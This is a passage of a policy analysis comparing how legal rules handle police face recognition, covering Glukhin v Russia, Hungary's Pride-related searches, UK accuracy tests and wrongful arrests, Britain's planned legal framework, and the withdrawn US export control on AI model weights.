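The European Court of Human Rights had already considered face recognition at a protest, in a case where police apparently used both retrospective and live identification. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom Russia was prosecuting for peaceful protests. Police found pictures and a video of the journey on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week after the journey. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

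Glukhin said officers had told him that the metro's face-recognition cameras had identified him. He couldn't prove it, because Russian law did not require police to keep a record of such searches or show it to him. The European Court accepted that the police had used the technology, partly because the Russian government did not expressly deny it. This was a sensible way to deal with missing records, and a Hungarian marcher might need a court to do the same.

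In July 2023, the Court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that using face recognition in this way required a high level of justification, and that live use required the "highest level of justification". Russia fell far short of both because the protest was peaceful, the offence was minor, and nobody claimed that Glukhin had endangered anyone. The Court added that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from speaking or assembling.

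The Court therefore agreed with the EU that live identification is worse, but it treated timing as one consideration among several, much as a factor test would. It assessed the identification from Telegram and the search in the metro together, so the judgment does not strictly settle whether the Telegram identification alone would have been unlawful, though most of the reasoning applies to it. Hungary is bound by the same human-rights convention, and a marcher fined for peaceful attendance could rely on *Glukhin* without proving how quickly the police ran the search. That is a considerable advantage over the AI Act, although a case in Strasbourg takes years.

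### Hungary after Orbán

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. Nine days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 child-protection law, on which the assembly ban relied, violated EU law. Wahl (2026) notes in *Hungary*, a chronology of the country's legal reforms, that this was the first time the Court had found a breach of the EU's founding values themselves. The case did not concern face recognition. Péter Magyar became prime minister on 9 May, and on 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges against the organisers of the Budapest and Pécs marches.

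Magyar's government was slower to change the law. According to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), Magyar said in June that police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules, but that the government was ready to amend them if civil groups thought it necessary. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő jogszabályok visszavonását* (2026) reports that nine days later, six groups asked the government to repeal the assembly ban and its fines and to restore the old limits on face recognition. They also wanted a public consultation on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology. The police allowed the 2026 march, but the 2025 rules were still in force.

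On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the provisions on sexual and gender diversity from the child-protection law. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), the new wording aims to protect minors from material that could seriously harm their development. If the assembly law still refers to that provision, police will find it much harder to justify banning Pride. But neither that article nor Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions from 2021 child protection law* (2026) mentions a change to the face-recognition rules, so they probably still stand.

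Hungary's face recognition rules cover any infraction, so they never depended on the Pride ban. Protesters can easily commit an infraction. Organising a demonstration at a different time or place from the one notified is an infraction, and police may treat marchers who go beyond the agreed route as traffic offenders. A later government could use face recognition against such protesters without passing a new law.

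### The five tests

If the harm is that people stay away from protests, the EU's timing trigger covers it poorly in Hungary. The trigger applies to searches during a march but not to the fines that police could issue from recordings. It would restrict few harmless uses, since a live search for people whose only offence is attending a peaceful march is hard to call harmless. Police can easily avoid the trigger by waiting, because the names and addresses they need to send fines will still be in the register a week later.

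Observability is just as weak. People at the marches could see vans but couldn't tell whether anyone was running a search. The authorities refused to disclose the system's speed when asked directly.

The EU's rules on advance authorisation cannot solve the problem of lead time, because the threat of a search can deter people before police run one. Hungarians knew about the fines and face searches three months before the 2025 march, but a ban on live use applies only once police start searching. Challenging the legislation itself would have been quicker in principle. Before the Pécs march, civil society groups asked the European Commission to open proceedings against Hungary and to seek a court order suspending the laws in the meantime (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). A year after the amendments, according to ECNL, Hungary's use of face recognition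 remained unchallenged.

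## Errors and wrongful arrests in live and later face searches

For the people who marched in Budapest, the main danger was being correctly identified. Face searches also pick out the wrong people, and the EU cites inaccuracy as one reason for restricting live searches more tightly than later ones. The known wrongful arrests give little support to that reason, because most of those whose origin is clear began with recorded images.

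### An alert or a list

Live systems used by British police alert officers only when a similarity score exceeds the cut-off. Most people who walk past aren't on the watchlist, so the system usually shouldn't produce an alert.

A later search usually begins with a picture of an unknown suspect and produces a ranked list of the most similar faces in a database. An operator reviews the list and passes any likely match to an investigator. If the police have never photographed the suspect, a system without a similarity cut-off will still return a list, and every candidate on it will be wrong, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, allowed for lists of up to 200 candidates in its tests, though police may use shorter ones.

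A false live alert affects someone who walked past the camera, while a false candidate in a later search can be anyone whose photograph is in the database, wherever they were at the time of the crime. That person may learn of the search only when police come to their door.

British police also run on-the-spot searches, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and checks the photo against a database. If the photo is blurred, the officer can take another.

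Live systems usually get better images, because police choose where to put the cameras and can adjust them, while detectives searching later have to use whatever picture exists. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings lists security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as typical sources. ZME Science reports a US government study in which systems matched clear mugshots with 99.9% accuracy but made more errors when pictures were blurred, dim or taken at an angle.

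Later searches also tend to use much larger databases, which raises the number of false matches. London's live watchlists held fewer than 10,000 images when the laboratory first tested them, while the Police National Database, which UK forces share, holds about 19 million custody photographs.

The officer's next step can matter more than either. After a live alert, the officer can talk to the person and look at their documents. After a later search, the investigator has only pictures to compare, and checking them is harder than it sounds because the software chose the candidates for their resemblance to the suspect. Investigators have more time to check than an officer responding to a live alert, but they may not use it.

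### What the laboratory measured

In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested NeoFace, the software that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police used for all three kinds of search. About 400 volunteers, including film extras and police cadets, walked repeatedly past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The laboratory then used the software to compare faces in the recorded video with the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody images of other people.

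At the software's default cut-off of 0.6, the live system recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks. It would raise a false alert for about one in 6,000 people not on the watchlist if the list held 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 if it held 1,000. These false alert rates are rough, because the laboratory scaled them down from its much larger list, on which it recorded only twelve false alerts in 4,000 walks.

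In the later and on-the-spot tests, the right person came first on the list every time. But the pictures were clear because the photographers generally retook bad ones, and Mansfield warns that results may be worse with poorer images. The perfect score also applies only to searches for people who were in the database.

The 2025 test filled part of that gap. It used the same volunteers to examine the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not. A strict cut-off removed every false match but also some correct ones.

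The National Physical Laboratory has since tested two other systems. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors within a certain range of cut-offs, again on good pictures. The Home Office has bought that algorithm to replace Cognitec's. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reported live results close to NeoFace's. According to Biometric Update, evaluations of Corsight followed Essex Police's decision to pause live deployments over possible accuracy and bias problems.

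| Search and software | Images searched | Cut-off | Right person found | False match for someone not in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, NeoFace | 1,000 | 0.60 | 89% | 0.002% |
| Live, NeoFace | 10,000 | 0.60 | 89% | 0.017% |
| Live, Corsight | 18,000 | 55 | 89% | 0.017% |
| Later, Cognitec | 180,000 | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% |
| Later, Cognitec | 180,000 | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| Later, Cognitec | 180,000 | 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
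| Later, Idemia | 180,000 | 3,500 | 100% | 0% |

Each company's software has its own scoring scale, so the cut-offs cannot be compared across systems.

### How many false matches to expect

For a live deployment, the calculation is simple:

expected false alerts = passers-by who are not on the watchlist × false-alert rate

If 10,000 people walk past and the watchlist has 10,000 faces, NeoFace would produce about 1.7 false alerts, based on its measured rate of one per 6,000 people. With a watchlist of 1,000 faces, it would produce about one false alert in every six such deployments.

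At the higher rate, three million passers-by would produce about 500 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports only ten from more than three million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025. The cut-off may explain much of the difference. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the force's minimum as 0.6 but its typical setting as 0.64, at which the laboratory recorded no false alerts. The stricter setting also misses more wanted people, since it recognised volunteers on 79% of walks, compared with 85% at 0.6 under the same camera settings. However, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives the cut-off for that year as 0.6, and ten false alerts would be surprisingly few at that setting.

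For later searches, the equivalent sum is:

expected searches with a false match = searches for people not in the database × false-match rate

Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. Suppose, for illustration, that half are for people whose photographs it doesn't hold. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a cut-off of 0.7 and with the mix of people police usually arrest, 13% of such searches would return at least one false candidate. That would be about 1,600 of the 12,500 searches each month. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so the number would probably be much higher at the same cut-off. Most false candidates should go no further than the operator's screen, but nobody publishes how many are stopped there.

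Police have not disclosed which cut-off they use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the cut-off after learning in September 2024 that the system was biased. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

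In the laboratory, a cut-off strict enough to remove every false match still kept 92% of the correct ones. The number of candidates fell much more steeply in practice, which suggests either that many of the lost candidates were wrong or that real crime-scene pictures score far lower than the test pictures. Either would be a reason to doubt that the laboratory's accuracy figures describe everyday police work.

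### Differences by race, sex and age

At a cut-off of 0.8, the Cognitec algorithm returned a false match in 5.5% of searches for black people who were not in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Black women had the highest rate, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for black men and 0.1% for white women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29, at 5.2%, than for those over 41, at 0.1%.

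These rates describe the person in the picture, but the people harmed are those the search wrongly returns, who usually belong to the same group as that person. The National Physical Laboratory adds that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

NeoFace showed a similar pattern in live use when the cut-off was low. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers who triggered a false alert were black, although black volunteers made 29% of the walks. At 0.6 and above, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but there were very few false alerts to compare. The system recognised people under 21 on 84% of walks and those over 42 on 93%. Mansfield attributes part of this gap to crowding, because most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day and taller people hid some of them from the cameras.

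Bias in both kinds of search therefore depends partly on the cut-off for a match, which police can change. According to Biometric Update, no law or formal policy fixes the cut-off for live use, and Lindsey Chiswick, who leads British police work on live face recognition, has suggested lowering it in emergencies such as an ongoing terrorist attack. That could help officers find an attacker, but it would bring back false alerts and racial differences when officers are most likely to use force.

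The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people whom London's live system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on what share of the passers-by were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if the share was half, but only about 0.2% of the time if it was 30%. On this simple calculation, the Met's statement is right only if at least roughly half of the passers-by were black.

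### Arrests from live use in London

In the same year, London's live system produced 2,077 alerts, of which POST counts 2,067 as correct. The alerts led to 962 arrests. A correct alert shows only that the system recognised someone on the watchlist, and many people are on it because police want to check that they are obeying a court order.

Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them. According to South East Londoner, the share of live alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Criticism of accuracy based on the earliest British deployments is therefore out of date.

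The arrest total doesn't show how many of the 962 people the police would have found anyway. Some had avoided the police for years, including a man wanted since 2015 for harassing a woman, so the technology probably led to arrests that would not otherwise have happened.

### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture at two places on the high street in Croydon, south London. Officers watched the feeds remotely and switched the cameras on only when colleagues were in the street. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert from more than 470,000 people who walked past. Officers briefly stopped the person wrongly flagged.

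The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell by 21%. HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK* reports that after 13 deployments the Met had claimed a 12% fall in crime.

The cameras may have reduced crime, but the Met gave no figures for a similar area without them, so nobody can tell how much crime would have fallen anyway. Arresting 173 people, mostly for local offences, could plausibly have prevented some crimes, and other offenders may have stayed away. But the Met chose Croydon partly because crime there was high, and crime in places chosen for that reason often falls without any new measure. Neighbourhood police also took part in every operation, and more officers on the street might reduce crime by themselves.

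At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests imply that the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or just over 2% of the six months. The Met had also used live identification in Croydon before the pilot, so the period used for comparison may have included the technology too. A trial that randomly assigned cameras to some of a group of similar high streets would give a much better answer.

### Wrongful stops and arrests in Britain

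The best-documented live error in Britain happened near London Bridge in February 2024, when the system matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers stopped and questioned Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. His presence helped to correct the error, but the stop still lasted about 30 minutes, even though he had shown several identity documents.

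A more serious case is harder to classify. Police at a live deployment in London surrounded a 59-year-old roofer and accused him of a theft on the other side of the city, according to GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*. Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026), from a group that campaigns against police face recognition, adds that they held him for 24 hours and took him to court before he cleared his name. The Met maintains that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false live alert. Both accounts could be true if police had put the wrong man on the watchlist before the live search and the camera then correctly recognised him.

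Private systems can also lead to arrests. In *AI facial recognition wrongly flags a software engineer and midwife as criminals* (2026), Big Brother Watch describes the wrongful arrest of Rennea Nelson, a pregnant midwife, after a live system in an Essex shop identified her as a shoplifter.

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches on the Police National Database. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held him for nearly ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Choudhury thought the burglar in the footage looked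 about ten years younger than him.

Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said its investigators had compared the faces themselves after the software suggested a match. The human check therefore took place but did not catch the error. Choudhury's picture was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, and they have now added a second picture of him.

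South Wales Police paid damages to another man after holding him for 13 hours. He was only 32nd on the list of candidates, with a score of 37.3%, far below the 70% considered reasonable, according to *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by One Pump Court, the chambers of a barrister who worked on the claim. The operator still picked him as a possible match. A system with an enforced 70% cut-off would not have shown the operator his face.

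### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had matched his driving-licence photograph with a still from the shop's security video. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested* describes the still as blurry and low-resolution, and reports that police held Williams for 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but the police had taken his fingerprints, photograph and DNA, according to *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* from the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped to bring his case.

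Others spent much longer in custody. Police arrested Randal Quran Reid as he drove near Atlanta in November 2022, on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. He spent six days in jail and later received a $200,000 settlement, according to Biometric Update. Maryland police wrongly identified a woman who had never been to the state, and she spent six months in jail. The ACLU counts her as the fourteenth known victim of a wrongful arrest involving face recognition in the United States, which appears to be the highest published total as of late 2026.

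No published breakdown shows how many of the fourteen cases came from later searches, but Williams's certainly did. Reid and the woman jailed in Maryland had never visited the states concerned, so a live camera there could not have picked them out as they walked past. Another case, in New York, began with blurry security footage.

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known count. The ACLU accuses the Maryland police of hiding their use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrant, and defendants cannot challenge a face search they never learn about. Fortune (2024) quotes a warning that suspects in such cases often face strong pressure to plead guilty. An innocent person who pleads guilty is unlikely to be counted as wrongfully arrested.

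Detroit changed its rules in June 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, and they may not base an arrest on a photo line-up that came from a face search, as Fortune reports. If software picks someone because they look like the thief, a witness may pick them for the same reason, so the line-up adds little independent evidence. Detroit also agreed to review its face recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and tell a prosecutor about any arrest made without independent evidence.

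### Which kind is riskier?

The evidence links wrongful arrest and long detention to later searches, but it doesn't establish a rate, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests there have been. The usual totals are also hard to compare, because live systems scan passers-by, while a later search usually starts with a suspect police intend to find. In 2024, British police scanned 4.6 million faces live in England and Wales and ran 252,798 later searches.

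Live use is more likely than later searches to cause a mistaken stop in the street, which can be frightening even when it is short. It also processes the faces of far more people whom nobody suspects. People who object to that have good reason to consider live use worse, however accurate it becomes. London's low error rate reflects strict settings, good cameras and officers who check alerts. A force that used a lower cut-off or a much larger watchlist could have a considerably higher error rate.

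### The five tests

If the harm is wrongful arrest, a trigger limited to live police searches has poor coverage. It would miss the cases of Williams, Choudhury and the man in South Wales. It would also miss the midwife's case, because a shop ran that search. It would cover the roofer's arrest, though the error may have happened earlier. Its excess is very high, since only ten of more than three million scans in London produced a false alert.

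Police who avoid rules on live face searches by waiting to search a recording could make errors more harmful. They lose the chance to question the person on the spot, so a mistake that might have ended after five minutes could lead to an arrest at home.

Outsiders can observe live use more easily, because British police publish the number of faces scanned, false alerts and arrests. They publish little about later searches beyond how many they run. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, learned of the Cognitec bias more than a year after police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Better records should make live errors easier to find, yet most of the known wrongful arrests come from later searches.

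Detroit's rule applies between the match and the arrest, which leaves less time to act than a rule on live searches does, but still enough to prevent a wrongful arrest.

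## Britain's plan for one law on police face recognition

Britain has no statute written specifically for police use of face recognition. In December 2025 the government set out to draft one, and proposed weighing the circumstances of each use instead of separating live searches from later ones. This factor test was an alternative to the EU's approach, which depends on when the search takes place. Eleven months later the government announced what it would put in the law, including a condition that makes sense only for live use.

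### Three uses and a patchwork of law

The *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes three police uses of face recognition. The first is live identification, which ten forces in England and Wales had tried by then. The second is searching custody photographs later with a picture from a crime scene, which every force could do. The third is checking someone on the spot with a phone app, so that officers don't have to take the person to a police station. Only two forces had the app in 2025. By November 2026 the Metropolitan Police was trying it with 100 officers, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that officers could scan people without their consent.

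On-the-spot checks are hard to classify under any rule based on timing. The person is still there, as in live identification, but the officer has already chosen one face to check, as in most later searches. The app scans nobody else in the street.

For all three uses, police rely on common-law powers, which come from court decisions rather than from Parliament. They must also follow equality, human-rights and data-protection law, as well as police guidance. According to the Home Office, a Croydon resident who wanted to understand the cameras on the high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments. The law on DNA and fingerprints is much more specific. Parliament has decided when police may take them and how long they may keep them, partly according to the offence.

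Under this patchwork, South Wales Police lost a case in the Court of Appeal in 2020, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. In its *Facial recognition consultation* (2026), the human-rights group Liberty describes the case as the first of its kind in the world. The High Court rejected a similar challenge to the Met's policy in 2026.

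The Home Office maintains that police can already use the technology lawfully. It wants a new law because current law doesn't give police enough confidence to use it "at significantly greater scale", and because the public finds the rules hard to understand. Ministers therefore expect the new law to support more face searches as well as limit them.

### Nine factors

The consultation covers all three uses, but the Home Office deliberately did not distinguish between them in its questions. It said the law has to work for every existing and possible use, and that the effect on people's rights depends on a range of circumstances. It listed nine such circumstances, which two invented cases illustrate.

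In the first case, police have a photograph of a man wanted for murder and good reason to think he will pass through a railway station that afternoon. They put up signs and scan the faces of 5,000 passers-by against a watchlist containing only his. In the second, a shop's camera films a stranger stealing a bottle of whisky. The police find no match among custody photographs, so they want to compare the picture with the passport database.

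| Factor | Live scan for the murder suspect | Later passport search for the shoplifter |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the harm | Murder | A stolen bottle |
| Whether people supply their data voluntarily | Passers-by do not | Holders supplied a photograph, but to get a passport |
| Open or covert, with or without explicit consent | Open, without consent | Holders are unaware of the search |
| Public or private place | A station | A shop |
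| Whether the person is the intended subject | One man is, the passers-by are not | The thief is, other passport holders are not |
| Who has access to the data and results | The police team | Home Office staff, then the police |
| Whether the aim is to locate, identify or make inferences | To locate a known man | To identify an unknown one |
| Number of people affected, and how much | 5,000, briefly | Tens of millions, mostly without noticing |
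| Whether the data was collected for another purpose | No | Yes |

The live scan is easier to justify because the crime is far more serious, the search is done openly and affects far fewer people, and the police are using a picture of their own suspect. Home Office staff, who run passport searches for the police, would already have to refuse the search for the shoplifter. Their published policy limits such searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life, and requires the police to have exhausted less intrusive alternatives.

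The EU's AI Act ranks the two cases in the opposite order. The live scan would need a national law and the permission of a court or an independent authority. The shoplifter search would need no authorisation under the Act, even after the rules on later searches begin to apply, because the police would be identifying a suspect for the first time. Data-protection law might still prevent the search.

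The comparison would be harder if the police scanned the station for the shoplifter and searched the passport database for the murderer, because the factors would conflict. The live scan would affect fewer people but for a trivial reason, while the passport search would affect tens of millions for a very good one. The Home Office didn't propose any weights for the factors, so two careful officials could disagree about either search.

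Timing itself isn't one of the nine factors, but the aim of the search partly reflects it, since police usually run a live search to locate someone and a later one to identify someone. The best reason for treating live use differently is the need to act on a match at once, which none of the factors directly covers.

Urgency affects who must authorise a search. Under current police guidance, a superintendent approves live deployments, but force policies may allow an inspector to do so when there is an imminent threat and little time. A superintendent must then decide as soon as practicable whether the deployment may continue. The consultation proposed that authorisation under the new law should also depend on urgency, along with the seriousness of the harm, the place, the source of the data and the number of faces. Urgency makes it easier for British police to start live use, whereas the EU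 treats the lack of time to check a match as a reason to restrict it. Both positions are reasonable, but British inspectors approve urgent scans when false alerts are hardest to correct.

For protests, the Home Office suggested that police might be justified in searching footage of a crowd if it showed a violent assault or significant criminal damage. Under that test, Hungary's searches for people who merely attended a march would not be justified, however long the police waited, because the offence is so minor. The Home Office also suggested that police might use face recognition before a protest if that "helps to keep the event safe for the majority". This test is much looser, and police could argue that almost any large demonstration meets it.

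### What the public accepts

The Home Office also surveyed 3,920 adults in England and Wales about how acceptable they found each use.

| Use | Always or usually acceptable | Sometimes | Never | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later identification | 81% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 66% | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Live, against crime | 59% | 29% | 8% | 4% |
| On-the-spot checks | 50% | 34% | 11% | 5% |

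The public does seem to distinguish between live and later use, with a gap of 22 percentage points for crime in general. But the gap shrank to 7 points or less when the survey asked about particular offences. For murder, 91% accepted later use and 89% accepted live use. The largest gap was for burglary, theft and robbery, at 83% against 76%. The offence made far more difference, with support for live use falling from 89% for murder to 56% for antisocial behaviour. This is fairly good evidence that people care more about why police are searching than when, and it supports the Home Office's decision to put seriousness first.

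A use's popularity with respondents isn't evidence of how much harm it does. Later identification was the most popular use, yet it accounts for most of the known wrongful arrests whose origin is clear. Respondents may have pictured the police finding a criminal rather than arresting someone who looks like one. On-the-spot checks were the least popular, even though the app scans only one person at a time, perhaps because people can easily imagine being that person.

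### The replies

The consultation drew 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The main disagreement was over whether live use needs its own rule.

Liberty's formal reply, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, recommends a model inspired by the EU's AI Act. Liberty would prohibit live face recognition by default, allow only exceptions like the EU's, and require independent authorisation for every deployment. Police could still use it to look for a missing child, but they could no longer scan shoppers on a street against a general watchlist.

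Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, also wants strict limits but warned against copying the EU. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* describes the Act's safeguards as vague at best and otherwise open to evasion in many situations. That criticism is fair, because police can often avoid the ban by waiting for a crowd to leave. It applies less to Liberty's proposal if Parliament also writes strict rules for recordings, which the EU model allows.

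Gikay, who had argued against a full EU ban on live use, also opposed blanket bans and moratoria in Britain. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends an Act with general rules and key safeguards, leaving the details to secondary legislation, which ministers can change more easily. When police want to search a database that isn't their own, riskier searches would need a higher level of authorisation. These tiers of authorisation would make a factor test easier to use, because an officer would only have to identify the search's tier. They would also give ministers considerable power to move a search from one tier to another.

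The law-reform charity JUSTICE (2026) agreed with the Home Office that the law shouldn't depend on the technology, and wanted it to depend on a tool's purpose and function. But it asked for the law to cover more bodies, including councils and the tax and benefits authorities, and for time to examine a draft bill before Parliament debates it. It also asked the government to pause its plan for 40 new live-recognition vans. That request is reasonable, because the vans could make it normal to use a mixed watchlist on an ordinary street before Parliament has decided whether to allow it.

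Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) welcomed the consultation as urgent because both police and private companies had adopted face recognition without any specific legislation. The Home Office had proposed to cover only law enforcement, leaving shops and nightclubs under general data-protection law. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, supported responsible police use but insisted in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data-protection law must remain central to any new system.

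### What the government decided

The government published its decision on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the new law will cover the police and other public bodies, and set out specific powers and obligations for users of the technology. A single independent body will take over the work of several existing ones and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could ask a court to stop a force from using face recognition. The government also promised a statutory code of practice for police, a separate code for businesses, and independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

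Live use apparently gets its own rule. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces a specific law under which police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. The wording covers face recognition in general, but it makes no sense for a detective trying to identify a burglar from a doorbell video. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism* reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, also spoke of legal "parameters and principles" for live use. Jones gave an unpaid parking fine as an example of something police should not use it for.

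This is much less strict than Liberty's ban. The announcement includes no list of serious crimes and no duty to ask a court. "Could be present" is also a weak condition, because a wanted person could nearly always be on a busy street in a large city. Police would be much more restricted if they had to name the person and give reasons for expecting them there, as in the European Commission's example of a drug suspect at a festival.

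It also isn't clear who counts as wanted. In the same announcement, the government praises face recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. If the other 79 were complying with their conditions, they were not wanted in the ordinary sense. In that case, either the new condition would rule out such an operation, or "wanted" means anyone the police choose to put on a watchlist.

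William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, currently oversees part of this field. In February, Webster asked in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) for a regulator able to put principles such as necessity into practice. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the government's direction but says it lacks detail in several important areas. Webster wants to know how officials will measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code, who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. The answers will have to wait for the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November.

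### The five tests

The plan covers nearly all police use of face recognition because it applies to every kind of police face search. It includes the later searches that led to the arrests of Alvi Choudhury and the man in South Wales, but the nine factors might not have prevented either arrest. They measure interference with privacy, and none concerns the quality of the picture or how police check a match. A search of custody photographs for a burglar would probably satisfy them. Testing the software for bias wouldn't stop an operator from picking the 32nd face on a list. Shops will have only their own code, so the main law wouldn't cover the case of the midwife in Essex.

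Most of the later searches the law would cover probably harm nobody, so its excess is high. This matters less than it would with a ban, because a factor test can impose light duties on routine searches and heavy ones on searches of passport photographs.

Police would not avoid the plan's rules by scanning a recording after the crowd has left, because the same factors apply to recordings. They could still get around the rules by adding one murder suspect to a watchlist of thousands of minor offenders and using the murder to justify the whole scan. Parliament could prevent this by requiring a separate justification for each person or category on the list.

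An outsider cannot observe most of the factors. Someone walking past a van can see the camera, but not who is on the watchlist or how serious their offences are. Oversight will therefore depend largely on whether the new body can inspect the records, which is why Webster asked for powers of audit and inspection. Lead time should be good for planned operations, since the police know most of the circumstances before they start.

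The main drawback is that police use becomes harder to predict. With more than 800 searches a day on the national database alone, officers cannot weigh nine factors afresh each time, so either they will follow habit or the code will have to settle the common cases in advance. The code could, for example, let any trained officer search custody photographs for any crime but require a senior officer's approval and a serious crime for passport photographs. In Kaplow's terms, that would turn much of the factor test into a rule with many conditions. It would also help make police use "foreseeable", an aim in the Home Office's *Options assessment*. If the code leaves the weighing to each force, the Croydon resident still won't know from reading the law when police may search for her face, and a court could find that officers have too much discretion, as one did in 2020.

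## The US export control on model weights and its compute threshold

Britain's nine factors would require someone to weigh the circumstances of each use. Export control is simpler because it usually depends on a single event, such as a listed item leaving the country. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States added the weights of powerful AI models to its list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send such weights abroad. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The rule is still a useful example of what a transfer trigger can and cannot do. It also relied on a compute threshold, as other laws still do.

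### Classification 4E091

US export controls listed model weights under classification number 4E091, which covered any AI model trained with at least 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Anyone exporting these weights needed a licence, as did anyone abroad passing them on to another country or user.

Whether a recipient could get the weights depended mainly on where it had its headquarters. Companies from the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could receive them without a licence if they stored them securely, even at sites in most other countries. The bureau would normally refuse licences to everyone else. A British bank could therefore have kept the weights in a data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian bank would have needed a licence to receive them at its London office.

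The rule also applied to models trained outside the United States on chips covered by US export law. A French company could have needed the US government's permission to send its own model to a customer in India.

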